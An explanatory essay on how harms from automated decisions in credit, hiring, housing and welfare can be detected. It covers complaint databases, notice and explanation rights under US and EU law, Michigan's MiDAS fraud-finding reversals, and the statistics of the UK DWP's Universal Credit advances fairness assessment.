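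Real complaints show that victims in some communities are less likely to report harm. *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?* (2018), by Raval, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, compares the people who complained with the actual victims in nine consumer-protection cases, using company customer lists obtained by the authorities. It estimates that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the Black share of an area's population goes from zero to 100%, and by 43% for the same change in the Hispanic share. In a case about payday loan applications, majority-Black areas had 2.85 times the average number of victims per head but only 1.42 times the average number of complaints. Dai and colleagues' test, with a limit of 1.75, would not have flagged these areas, because their complaint rate was below the limit. The Black share made a statistically significant difference in six of the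 nine cases, and in an impostor scam majority-Black areas complained slightly more than their number of victims would predict.

Raval doubts that ignorance explains the gap, because the gap persisted among people who had lost thousands of dollars and must have noticed. He suspects that lower social trust is the cause. People who cannot see a harm may lack both the trust and the information to report it.

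He also proposes giving more weight to complaints from places that under-report. He estimates that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about double. But he could calculate the weights only because he had lists of victims, and nobody has such a list when a harm is unseen. Using weights from other cases would be risky, since the complaint rate in his nine cases ranged from 0.35 to 144 per 1,000 victims.

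### Catalogues of AI incidents

The name "incident database" more often refers to a catalogue of events in which AI reportedly caused harm or nearly did. Examples are the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which scans news headlines worldwide. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, point out that the entries are typically news events and can involve any system. The OECD's definition, quoted in *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), allows a "series of events" to be one incident, so all of Australia's unlawful Robodebt claims could appear as a single entry.

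An analyst can count the entries but has no population to compare them with. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) therefore asks for better data on exposure, which epidemiologists use to turn case counts into rates. The *Pragmatic classification framework* argues that under-reporting is so severe that even a catalogue that overcounts some incidents probably gives a lower bound for most kinds of harm. That seems right, but a lower bound on harm from AI in general does not help a regulator decide which tenant score to examine.

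Unseen harms are also less likely to be catalogued, because they reach the news only after somebody has found them by other means. Catalogues are more useful to people who already suspect a harm. A tenant with a low score, for example, can look up whether anyone has challenged the same company. The AI Incident Database groups events with similar causes and harms as variants of one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports that the database's editors do this grouping by hand.

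### Complaint databases and Article 85

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) runs a database of individual complaints. It received more than 6.6 million in 2025, 88% of them about credit reporting, according to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026). It forwards complaints to the companies, which normally have 15 days to reply. This can work well for plain errors. Companies closed 40% of the credit-reporting complaints with relief other than money, a category that includes correcting a credit file.

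The bureau handles complaints one at a time, whereas the staff of the vaccine database look for unusually frequent side effects. Dai, Raji and colleagues knew of no enforcement action or law that had come from pooling the CFPB's complaints, although academics had found troubling patterns in them. But Jacobs, a data reporter at the news organisation ProPublica, has repeatedly used the complaints to find stories, and writes in *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers* (2026) that they also helped investigators and regulators to spot problems.

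Running Dai and colleagues' test on this database would be difficult. The annual report breaks complaints down by place, age and military service but not by race or sex, and only about a tenth of complainants gave their age. Complaints have also roughly doubled in each of the past two years, which the CFPB attributes partly to credit-repair firms and to AI agents that send duplicate and spurious submissions. If such firms file in bulk for clients in one state, that state will be over-represented whether or not its residents face more errors.

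The bureau has responded by making it harder to complain. It now tells people to dispute a credit-report error with the reporting company first, and in June 2026 it announced a wider overhaul (Consumer Finance Monitor, *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System*, 2026). In August it stopped publishing consumers' own accounts of what had happened, arguing that they were unverified, one-sided and unrepresentative, and could mislead consumers and needlessly harm companies' reputations. The accounts are certainly unrepresentative, but outsiders could search them for mentions of a score or an instant refusal, which may appear even in complaints filed under the wrong heading. The old accounts remain public, and the bureau still collects new ones and shares complaint information with other agencies, so the change hurts journalists and researchers more than regulators.

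Article 85 of the European Union's AI Act lets "any natural or legal person" with grounds to believe that somebody has infringed the Act complain to a market surveillance authority. These authorities are the public bodies that enforce the Act's rules on AI products. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a trade union could complain about hiring software on behalf of applicants who have never heard of the software.

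Under the text in EduVerse's *Remedies and penalties*, the authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance and handle them by its own procedures. The article does not require it to record which groups complain or to compare complaints. A complaint must also allege a breach of the Act, which is hard for someone who doesn't know that a system was involved. For individual remedies, the European Commission's *Recital 170* refers people to existing EU and national law.

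Campaign groups also collect reports. In May 2025 AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation, opened an online form for people who suspect that an algorithm has discriminated against them over a job, a loan or a benefit. It said in *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025) that it would investigate the reports. The Algorithmic Justice League has a similar form in the United States. Both forms accept reports about any system, so they are better for finding cases to investigate than for estimating how often a particular system causes harm.

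### People who find each other

People also compare experiences without any official database. *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power* (DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein, 2024) collects 96 cases in which people responded to harm from an algorithm they did not control. Twitter users who noticed racial bias in how the site cropped photographs tested the cropping together, and Twitter changed how it used the algorithm. When an algorithm set British students' A-level exam grades, protests led the authorities to replace the grades with teachers' assessments. In Australia, people who had received Robodebt notices shared their stories online under the hashtag #NotMyDebt.

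In all three cases people could see the result and had a good idea where it came from. The students could also compare their grades with their teachers' expectations. A rejected job applicant has neither advantage and does not know who else applied.

An adviser can sometimes connect cases when the people harmed cannot. A counsellor who sees many clients may notice a repeated refusal that each client puts down to bad luck. Dutch lawyers, for example, found a pattern in student-grant checks by comparing their clients' files. *Automated Decision-Making Systems and Discrimination* (Wulf, 2022), a guidebook that AlgorithmWatch published for German anti-discrimination counsellors, explains how to recognise cases that involve automated decisions.

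Another approach is to collect results instead of complaints. FairFare, a tool for ride-hailing drivers, pools information about their pay, so a driver can contribute without first deciding that a particular fare was unfair. Dai, Raji and colleagues report that its statistics helped drivers to organise and had a direct effect on legislation. The same approach would suit car insurance. A woman who thinks €900 is a normal price could still contribute her quote, and comparing it with others might show that it is not. The contributors would still be volunteers, and somebody would have to keep paying for the project. UberCheats, an earlier browser extension for checking drivers' pay, no longer exists.

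## Notices and explanations owed to the person affected

Lawmakers can try to make complaining easier by requiring lenders, employers and agencies to tell people about decisions against them and the reasons. American credit law has required such notices for about half a century, so it gives a good idea of how much a person can learn from one.

### A refusal letter from a US lender

An American lender that refuses an application must send an adverse action notice. Two federal laws govern the notice's contents. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which bans discrimination in lending, gives the lender 30 days to respond. The lender must state its main reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them, under the rule quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), which regulates companies that compile files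 on consumers, requires the lender to disclose that it used outside information such as a credit report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

The letter below is invented, but it follows the CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022), a template for refusals based on a score.

> Thank you for applying for a car loan. We are unable to approve your request. Our scoring system awards points for each fact we consider, and your application did not earn enough. The main reasons were your type of occupation, too little experience with credit, and recent inquiries from other lenders. Your credit score was 655, on a scale from 300 to 850. The credit bureau named below gave us information but took no part in our decision. You can get a free copy of your report from the bureau within 60 days and dispute any errors in it.

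The applicant learns from this letter that software scored her, which facts counted against her, and where she can check some of them. She can find out whether the bureau has confused her with someone who applied for ten credit cards last month.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of the ECOA rules, describes one method lenders can use to choose the reasons they give for denying credit. The lender finds the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed.

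| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of occupation | 15 | 40 | 25 |
| Credit experience | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 30 | 5 |
| Income | 50 | 45 | none |
| Existing debts | 40 | 35 | none |

The lender names the three factors with a shortfall, but it does not have to send her the table or explain how or why a factor counted against her. The CFPB accepts "length of residence" as a reason, for example, even if the lender does not say that the applicant's was too short. So she does not learn which occupations score better, how many points she lost for hers, or that she missed the pass mark by 40 points.

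The reasons given must be the real ones. According to the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*, a lender cannot simply tick the nearest reason on a standard form. If its score counts the age of an applicant's car, the lender must say so, even if she cannot see how that relates to repaying a loan.

Giving applicants specific reasons for a decision is harder when a machine-learning model uses hundreds of facts. Pasquale (2025), in *Data Access and AI Explainability*, imagines a lender that collects 500 data points per person, including websites visited, groceries and music playlists. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) thinks that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. But if a model took off one point for each of 100 small habits, four reasons would explain only 4 of the 100 points lost. In 2022 the bureau issued a circular telling lenders that they could not excuse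 vague reasons by saying their model was too complex to interpret, as Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03* explains. It withdrew the circular in May 2025. The regulation still requires lenders to give specific reasons, but they no longer have the bureau's guidance on how that applies to such models.

Americans are owed less explanation for decisions outside credit. The FCRA also covers insurers and employers that rely on outside reports, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA*. But an employer that ranks applicants on what they entered in its own form generally owes them no explanation under federal law, so someone in Derek Mobley's position can be rejected a hundred times without a federal right to know why.

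### The European right to an explanation

In the European Union, the right to an explanation comes mainly from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers personal data of every kind. People can ask an organisation what data it holds about them. If the organisation has made a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them, they can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

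The leading ruling on what those words require came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator turned a customer down after a credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, had assessed her creditworthiness automatically. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. An Austrian court found that the agency had broken the law by failing to explain its assessment, but the court that had to enforce this judgment did not know what a sufficient explanation would contain.

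The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that a company that assesses credit automatically must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how (CJEU, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over the algorithm is not enough. The court suggested that the company could tell customers how much different data would have changed the result. An Austrian applicant might then learn that she would have passed after three years at her address instead of eight months, whereas an American notice might list only "length of residence".

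Dun & Bradstreet had also failed to justify withholding the information. The court held that a company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. A country cannot have a rule that trade secrets always take priority over the customer's access.

The same court had ruled on who has to explain a decision in a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws heavily on it. A European agency in that position cannot argue, as SafeRent did in Mary Louis's case, that it only supplied a report.

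A customer has to ask for an explanation, so she must already suspect that a system was involved and know whom to approach. The duty to explain the logic also applies only to fully automated decisions, which gives companies a reason to argue that an employee made the final choice.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make using output from high-risk AI systems, which include many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. Someone who is seriously affected by such a decision, and who thinks it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision from the organisation that used the system. Legislators added the article after critics objected that the first draft gave individuals no way to seek redress, according to *Toward empowering AI governance with redress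 mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025). The article does not apply where other EU law already grants the same right. It may also take time to have an effect, since EU bodies agreed in May 2026 to delay implementation of the Act, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026).

### A correct reason that hides a pattern

Suppose a lender refuses everyone without 24 months of unbroken income records and approves everyone else. Of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who apply, 100 men and 400 women lack these records, many of the women because they took unpaid leave to look after a child. All 500 get a letter that correctly gives "insufficient income history" as the reason.

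A woman who checks her records finds nothing to correct. If the lender follows the EU court's suggestion, it will also tell her that she would have got the loan with 24 months of records instead of 19. This is accurate and may help her decide when to apply again, but she still cannot see that the rule excludes 40% of women and 10% of men. The selection rates are therefore 60% for women and 90% for men, an impact ratio of 0.67.

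The lender may be able to defend its test by showing that people with gaps in their income default much more often and that no other test predicts this as well. But nobody will ask it to prove this until somebody notices the difference, and an accurate letter makes that less likely. A woman who is told the correct reason will probably conclude that she applied too soon, whereas without one she might have suspected unfair treatment.

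The refusal letters would be more useful if they were pooled. In this example, women make up half the applicants but receive 80% of the letters, 1.6 times their share. If refused men and women were equally ready to report, Dai and colleagues' test for pooled reports could detect this disparity, and a database that recorded the stated reason for each refusal would show which rule caused it.

### Colorado, California and Illinois

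Three American states require notices about automated decisions well beyond credit.

| State | What people must receive | Start date | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | A "clear and conspicuous notice" before use, then a plain-language account of the decision and the system's role within 30 days of a bad outcome | 1 January 2027 | Enacted in May 2026, with detailed rules due by the start date |
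| California | A notice before use that covers how the system works, the right to opt out and the right to more information | 1 January 2027 | Regulations final |
| Illinois | Notice to employees that the employer uses AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and dismissal | 1 January 2026 | In force |

Colorado's law replaces one from 2024 that never took effect. The earlier law required organisations that used AI systems to take steps to prevent discrimination, whereas the new one mainly requires notice and disclosure, according to Brightmine's *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*. This is a significant loss for people who cannot see that they were harmed, because it leaves rejected applicants to look for problems themselves, without the full set of results that the employer or landlord has.

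If Louis applied for a flat in Denver in 2027 and a score counted against her, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) would require the landlord to describe the score's role in the refusal and tell her how to find out the software's name, its developer and the kinds of data it used. That is more than most people are told now. She could correct wrong data and ask for a review by someone with the power to change the decision, though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". She could not demand a correction of the score itself, because the law exempts opinions, predictions and scores.

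Draft rules from August, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), would also require the landlord to disclose her actual score and the personal data behind it. An employer that rejected applicants for their socioeconomic status, inferred from their job history and address, would have to disclose that inference. These disclosures would be more detailed than the ECOA letter and could reveal a proxy to someone who knew what to look for.

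The department revised the draft in October, but businesses still object. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues for the US Chamber of Commerce that parts of the draft go beyond the statute or are unworkable, and asks for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules appear. The attorney general has offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Consumer groups including EPIC, a privacy organisation, want stronger rules. A lawsuit by x.AI could also delay the start date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

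Colorado's law would not help several of the people described earlier. It excludes advertising, so the woman who never sees the mechanic's job ad would still not know about the job. It excludes fraud prevention, so a parent picked by software for a fraud check might never learn why. Insurers already subject to a separate Colorado law on algorithms count as complying, which leaves out the driver with the €900 quote. Individuals cannot sue over a missing notice. Only the attorney general can enforce the duty, usually after giving the company 60 days to fix the problem. The legislature has budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work needs two-fifths of one employee.

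California requires a fuller notice than Colorado, but for fewer decisions. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the rules apply only to businesses above certain thresholds, such as roughly $28 million in annual revenue, and only where a system makes the decision without human involvement. An employer can therefore avoid the rules by having a recruiter who understands the score review it alongside the other evidence, with authority to overrule it. That may well produce better decisions, but the applicant then has no right under these rules to know that there was a score. California's rules also omit insurance and public benefits, which Colorado covers at least in part.

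Where the rules apply, a business must let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. A hiring tool that only assesses ability to do the job can be exempt from this requirement if it works and does not unlawfully discriminate. Applicants cannot judge whether a tool meets these conditions, because they would need to see other people's results.

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act requires employers to notify "an employee" when they use AI in employment decisions, including recruitment. How far this helps outside applicants depends on how the state applies it. The amendment also forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect or to use postcodes as a proxy for protected characteristics. Since 2020, a separate Illinois law has required employers to tell applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyse their recorded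 video interviews.

### What people do with notices

Notices given before a decision reach people when they have the least reason to read them. In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2018), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 students to sign up to a social network that did not exist. They found that 74% skipped the privacy policy, and 98% missed a clause in the terms of service requiring them to give up their first-born child as payment. A job applicant who has just spent an hour on a form will probably not read a linked notice about automated tools any more closely, especially if the only way to decline is not to apply.

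People who have just lost something have more reason to read the letter, but few act on it. American health insurers must explain a denial and how to appeal it, yet patients appeal only about 31 of every 10,000 denials.

Some people never receive a notice. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to tell candidates at least ten business days beforehand and to publish bias audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had student investigators check 391 employers, and they found notices from 13. The other 378 did not necessarily break the law. An employer might not use such a tool, might notify candidates individually, or might decide that the law does not cover its software, a judgment the city largely leaves to employers. An applicant who finds no notice cannot tell which explanation is right, and a regulator would struggle to enforce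 the duty from outside for the same reason.

The best argument for notices is that they let people correct wrong data. In a 2013 US Federal Trade Commission study, researchers reviewed credit reports with 1,001 people. About a quarter found an error that could have affected their credit score, and about one in 20 participants moved into a better risk category after disputing errors, which could mean cheaper loans. The participants had expert help, which a refusal letter does not include, but nobody else was likely to catch these errors.

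Notices also lead to lawsuits. Louis could sue SafeRent because the landlord's email mentioned a score, and the Austrian customer's request led to a ruling that binds courts in every EU country. Pasquale adds that unions, journalists and campaigners use rights of access to expose bad practices, so one person's request can benefit many. A lender that has to give reasons must know them, which may discourage it from using a model it cannot explain and so protect even applicants who ignore the letter.

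The main criticism, from Pi and Proctor, is that seeking redress takes time, money, and technical and legal knowledge, which marginalised people often have little of. The applicant with the car loan letter has to order a report, read it, dispute an error, wait and apply again. If these systems wrongly refuse some people more often than others, those people have to go through this more often, with less money to do it.

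A regulator could do much of this work. Any lender that gives a reason for every refusal can count how often it gives each one, and can count separately for men and women if it knows or can estimate its applicants' sex. In the income example, a regulator with those counts would see the 400 women and 100 men without waiting for any of them to write in.

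## Statistics on real decisions

An organisation that keeps records of its decisions can search them for harm without waiting for a complaint. It can decide a sample of cases again and count the plain errors. To look for unequal treatment, it can compare how often a system selects people from different groups and, if the system flags people for checks, how often the flags prove correct in each group.

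### Michigan decides its fraud cases again

Between October 2013 and August 2015, Michigan used software called MiDAS to find fraud in unemployment benefit claims. *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Lawson, 2020), a federal court order, describes the system as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". When an employer's wage records did not match a claim, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. The software had no way to judge intent, but if she did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days on paper, it recorded that she had deliberately deceived the state. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.

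The state then demanded the money back, plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and could take both from tax refunds and wages. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in 2013. In May 2014 a questionnaire appeared in her online account, and she did not reply. A year later the state charged her $7,095 and a penalty of $28,380. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding after the deadline because the state made errors in notifying them.

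The agency stopped making automatic findings in August 2015 and began to decide the cases again. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reported that 20,965 (93%) of the 22,427 cases in the first batch, which the agency reviewed with the US Department of Labor, were not fraud. A settlement in another lawsuit committed the state to reviewing the rest. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final results, and MIRS News Service gives the total.

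| How the state first decided | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Software, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

Nobody had appealed in any of these cases. Appeals had settled only 4,955 others, about 7% of the total. A state auditor had found that appeals confirmed fraud in just 8% of cases, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). Treating those appeals as typical would give an error rate of 92%, which is too high. People with stronger cases probably appeal more often, as in health insurance.

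The agency said that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. The 70% is therefore the error rate for accusations of fraud, and the rate for overpayments was much lower. The difference still mattered to the people accused, because someone who had innocently received $1,000 too much owed $1,000, but the state could demand $5,000 by treating the overpayment as fraud. In other cases the agency made a mistake like Robodebt's, counting quarterly wages against weeks in which the person had not earned them.

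Investigators may have handled different cases from those the software decided alone, and Lawson notes that staff could apply the same decision rules as the software. The table therefore does not establish that investigators halved the errors. Even when an investigator was involved, the agency reversed 44% of the findings.

Michigan had to review every case to refund people, and it set aside $20.8 million to do so. It could have found the problem with far less work. If the error rate was 85% from the start, re-deciding 20 random cases in the first month would have turned up about 17 mistakes. A random sample of 400 would have measured the rate to within about 3.5 percentage points.

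The sample of decisions has to be random, and reviewers should ideally not know the first decision, so that they are not tempted to agree with it. They also need evidence from outside the file, because a reviewer who reads the same wrong wage record as the software will reach the same wrong answer.

### Comparing selection rates

Re-deciding cases would find no mistakes at the lender that refuses everyone without 24 months of income records, because the lender applies its rule correctly. The inequality shows up only in the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by another's.

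Since the 1970s, American regulators have used the four-fifths rule as a rule of thumb to decide which ratios deserve attention. A ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign, but 0.8 is not a legal limit.

The impact ratio also depends on whether one counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of men and 96% of women, the ratio for approvals is 0.98, which looks harmless. But the lender refuses 2% of men and 4% of women, so women are twice as likely to be turned down.

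Chance can also produce a low ratio. Suppose a small firm interviews five of ten male applicants and three of ten female applicants. The ratio is 0.6, but if every applicant had the same 40% chance of an interview, a gap at least this large would appear about half the time. A significance test estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a gap significant if this would happen less than 5% of the time.

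With few applicants, the test will usually miss a real difference. Suppose software gives interviews to 10% of men and 8% of women, a ratio of exactly 0.8. Statisticians usually want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, which they call 80% power. The number of applicants needed in each group is roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) ÷ (0.10 − 0.08)² ≈ 3,200.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% convention and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle part measures how much the two rates vary by chance. The last part is the gap squared, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of applicants needed. If women's rate were 5%, about 430 applicants per group would be enough.

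An employer with 500 applicants of each sex would detect the difference between 10% and 8% only about one time in five. A small employer's finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that its software is fair. The software's vendor could pool many employers' records, but it would have to keep track of which job each person applied for. Suppose one employer interviews 20% of applicants for its job and another interviews 5%. If 800 men and 200 women apply for the first job, and 200 men and 800 women for the second, the pooled rates are 17% for men and 8% for women, although each employer interviews men and women at the same rate.

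### Comparing hit rates

A selection rate doesn't show whether the selections were justified. When a system flags people for fraud checks, the results of the checks give the hit rate, which is the share of flags that prove correct. If checks on one group find fraud half as often as checks on another, the system may be flagging the first group on weaker evidence.

This reasoning can fail when the groups differ in risk. Suppose a system calculates each person's exact chance of having committed fraud and is meant to check everyone whose chance is 20% or more. It does this for groups A and B, but in group C it also checks people whose chance is only 10%.

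| Group | Checked at 10% risk | Checked at 25% risk | Checked at 75% risk | Fraud found | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| B | 0 | 180 | 20 | 60 | 30% |
| C | 100 | 40 | 200 | 170 | 50% |

Group B has a low hit rate because fewer of its members are at very high risk, even though the system treats it the same as A. The system is stricter with group C, but C's many high-risk members raise its hit rate to the same level as A's. The hit rate therefore doesn't reveal the 100 people in C whom the system would have left alone in any other group.

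Hit rates are also only as reliable as the judgements about what counts as a hit. Suppose a system flags 1,000 citizens and 1,000 foreigners, of whom 200 citizens and 150 foreigners have committed fraud. Reviewers catch them all, but they also refuse 50 honest foreigners who cannot get a document from abroad in time. If those refusals count as hits, both groups have a hit rate of 20%, although only 15% of the flagged foreigners committed fraud. In Michigan, an investigator's agreement with the software would have counted as a hit, and the state later reversed 44% of those findings.

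### The UK's Universal Credit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age on low incomes. New claimants who cannot wait for the first payment can ask for an advance, which they later repay. In 2024–25 the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) paid 1.4 million advances worth £0.8 billion. Since 2021 it has used a machine-learning model to flag requests that may be fraudulent for review by an employee, who decides whether to pay.

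After pressure from campaigners, DWP published a fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, in July 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from different groups and how often an employee then refused to pay, which DWP counts as a correct referral. A figure of 2 means that a group's rate was twice the comparison group's.

| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Hit rate |
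|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The department treats a figure as notable if it falls outside 0.80 to 1.25, its version of the four-fifths rule. The referral rate of 1.13 for people aged 25 to 34 is within that range, so it is not notable. It is still statistically significant, because with so many requests even a small difference is unlikely to be due to chance. People aged 66 and over had a referral rate of 49.24, but they made up only 0.1% of the data, and the department advises caution about that result.

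The clearest problem concerns people aged 55 to 65. The model referred them nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and their referrals were much less likely to end in a refusal. Referrals of non-UK and UK nationals ended in a refusal at almost the same rate. *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), an inquiry by the citizens'-rights monitor IMA, reports the department's assurance that nationality is not a risk factor in the model. If so, other facts about the claims probably act as a proxy for it.

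The department uses a strange test, regarding a result as good when both figures are on the same side of 1, as they are for couples. But a referred couple was only about a quarter as likely to be refused as a referred single person, which suggests, if anything, that the model refers couples on weaker evidence. And if fraud were 2.27 times as common in one group as in another, a model that judged risk accurately could well refer that group 2.27 times as often, with the same hit rate for both groups.

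### What 2.27 means for an innocent claimant

The department published these multiples but not the underlying rates. Suppose the model refers 1% of the comparison group's requests, and employees refuse a fifth of those. For every 100,000 requests, the multiples then give these numbers:

| Group | Referred | Refused | Checked, then paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any comparison group | 1,000 | 200 | 800 |
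| Non-UK nationals | 2,270 | 440 | 1,830 |
| Aged 55–65 | 2,800 | 325 | 2,475 |
| Couples | 830 | 40 | 790 |

The invented refusal rate of 0.2% is close to reality. According to Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, over three years employees refused about 7,000 of the requests that the model flagged, less than 0.2% of all applications. The share of referrals that end in refusal is a guess.

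On these numbers, 1,830 non-UK nationals are checked and then paid, compared with 800 UK nationals. An innocent non-UK national is therefore about 2.3 times as likely to face a check as an innocent UK national, despite the nearly equal hit rates. The figure would still be about 2.3 if employees refused half of the referrals instead of the fifth guessed here.

This does not by itself show that the model is unfair. If fraud is more common among requests from non-UK nationals, a model with equal hit rates can protect innocent people equally only by catching a smaller share of that group's fraud. People would disagree about whether that is acceptable, and statistics cannot settle the question. The department also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. Some requests that look like a foreign claimant's may therefore come from someone else, though an honest foreign claimant faces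 the extra checks either way.

It helps to count the people who are checked and then paid, as the figures for couples show. Innocent couples are checked as often as innocent single people, although checks on couples find only a fifth as much to refuse.

### The department's reply

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination" and kept the model running. It argued mainly that a person always makes the decision. The employee does not see the risk score or learn that the model referred the request, and a refused claimant can ask for another advance. Requests that the model referred and an employee approved had a median delay of one day, while other requests were usually paid the same day. The department also promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities by age and nationality, and then repeat the analysis.

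Switching the model off might put everyone through more checks. Before the model, everyone who wanted an advance had to attend an interview, so most innocent people now face fewer checks. That benefit does not justify choosing unequally who is still checked.

A median of one day means that at least half of the approved people waited no more than a day longer. The median would be the same if a tenth of them had waited three weeks, a long time for someone who needs money for food. It also leaves out everyone who was refused, including anyone an employee refused by mistake. The assessment counts every refusal as a correct referral, so it cannot show how many were mistakes. The department could find out as Michigan did, by having different staff decide a random sample of the refusals again with fresh evidence.

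The model's direct savings are small compared with the size of the scheme. Trendall reports that they were less than £5 million in three years, or at most about £700 per refusal. The department credits its wider set of controls with preventing far more fraud.

The biggest gap is that the department tested only one protected characteristic, age. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, but analyses the answers only if at least 70% of people respond, and too few of those referred had responded. The assessment also states that nationality is not a protected characteristic, although the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include it. Amnesty International told Parliament that the department may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

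### Checking people at random

The department mixes some requests that the model rated low-risk into the employees' workload. This keeps employees from assuming that every request they see is suspicious, and it shows how much fraud the model misses. The department combines these low-risk requests with a random sample of high-risk ones to estimate what checks without a model would find. It calculates that the model's referrals are 2.9 times as likely to end in refusal as requests in this comparison sample. It says the two groups are combined "in equal proportions", which presumably means that it sampled the same fraction of each, because the ratio could not have exceeded 2 if half of the sample had been high-risk requests.

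Random checks can also reveal whether groups differ in risk, which hit rates cannot do on their own. Suppose random checks led to refusals for 0.5% of UK nationals. If the rate for non-UK nationals were also 0.5%, risk would not justify the model referring them 2.27 times as often. If it were about 1.1%, the difference in referrals would match the difference in refusals. By the sample-size formula above, telling these cases apart would take about 3,200 random checks per group, a small number next to 1.4 million advances. The published assessment uses the control group only to rate the model overall.

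Nearly all the people in a random sample are innocent, and each of them may have to wait an extra day for money. That delay is hard to avoid, because a model learns little about people whom nobody checks. The department trained its model on the outcomes of past requests, according to the model's entry in the government's register of algorithms, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*. If employees checked one group more often than others, or refused it more readily, a model trained on their decisions could repeat the pattern, and employees with the same habits would then confirm its referrals.

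### Whether algorithms are easier to test than people

Kim and Eisler argue that discrimination is easier to prove against an algorithm than against a human decision-maker, for three reasons. An algorithm is consistent, because it applies the same criteria to everyone, while a manager's view of a CV may depend on the time of day. It is replicable, because a tester can run it again with altered inputs. It is also what they call flat, meaning that it is a single process, with no mix of moods, habits and office culture to disentangle. A tester can run a model on a set of applicants and compare the results by race without understanding how the model works.

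In 2011 the US Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue Walmart together, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions about pay and promotion and the women could not point to a common practice. A company that screens people with a single program does have a common practice. If the company's lawyers argue that no fairer method would work as well, an expert with access to the program can test this by removing a factor and measuring what changes.

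MiDAS fits this argument well, since the same rules produced tens of thousands of findings. The UK advances system fits less well. Employees make the final decisions, so a test of the model alone would miss any bias among them. The department also plans to retrain the model, so a test of one version might not apply to the next.

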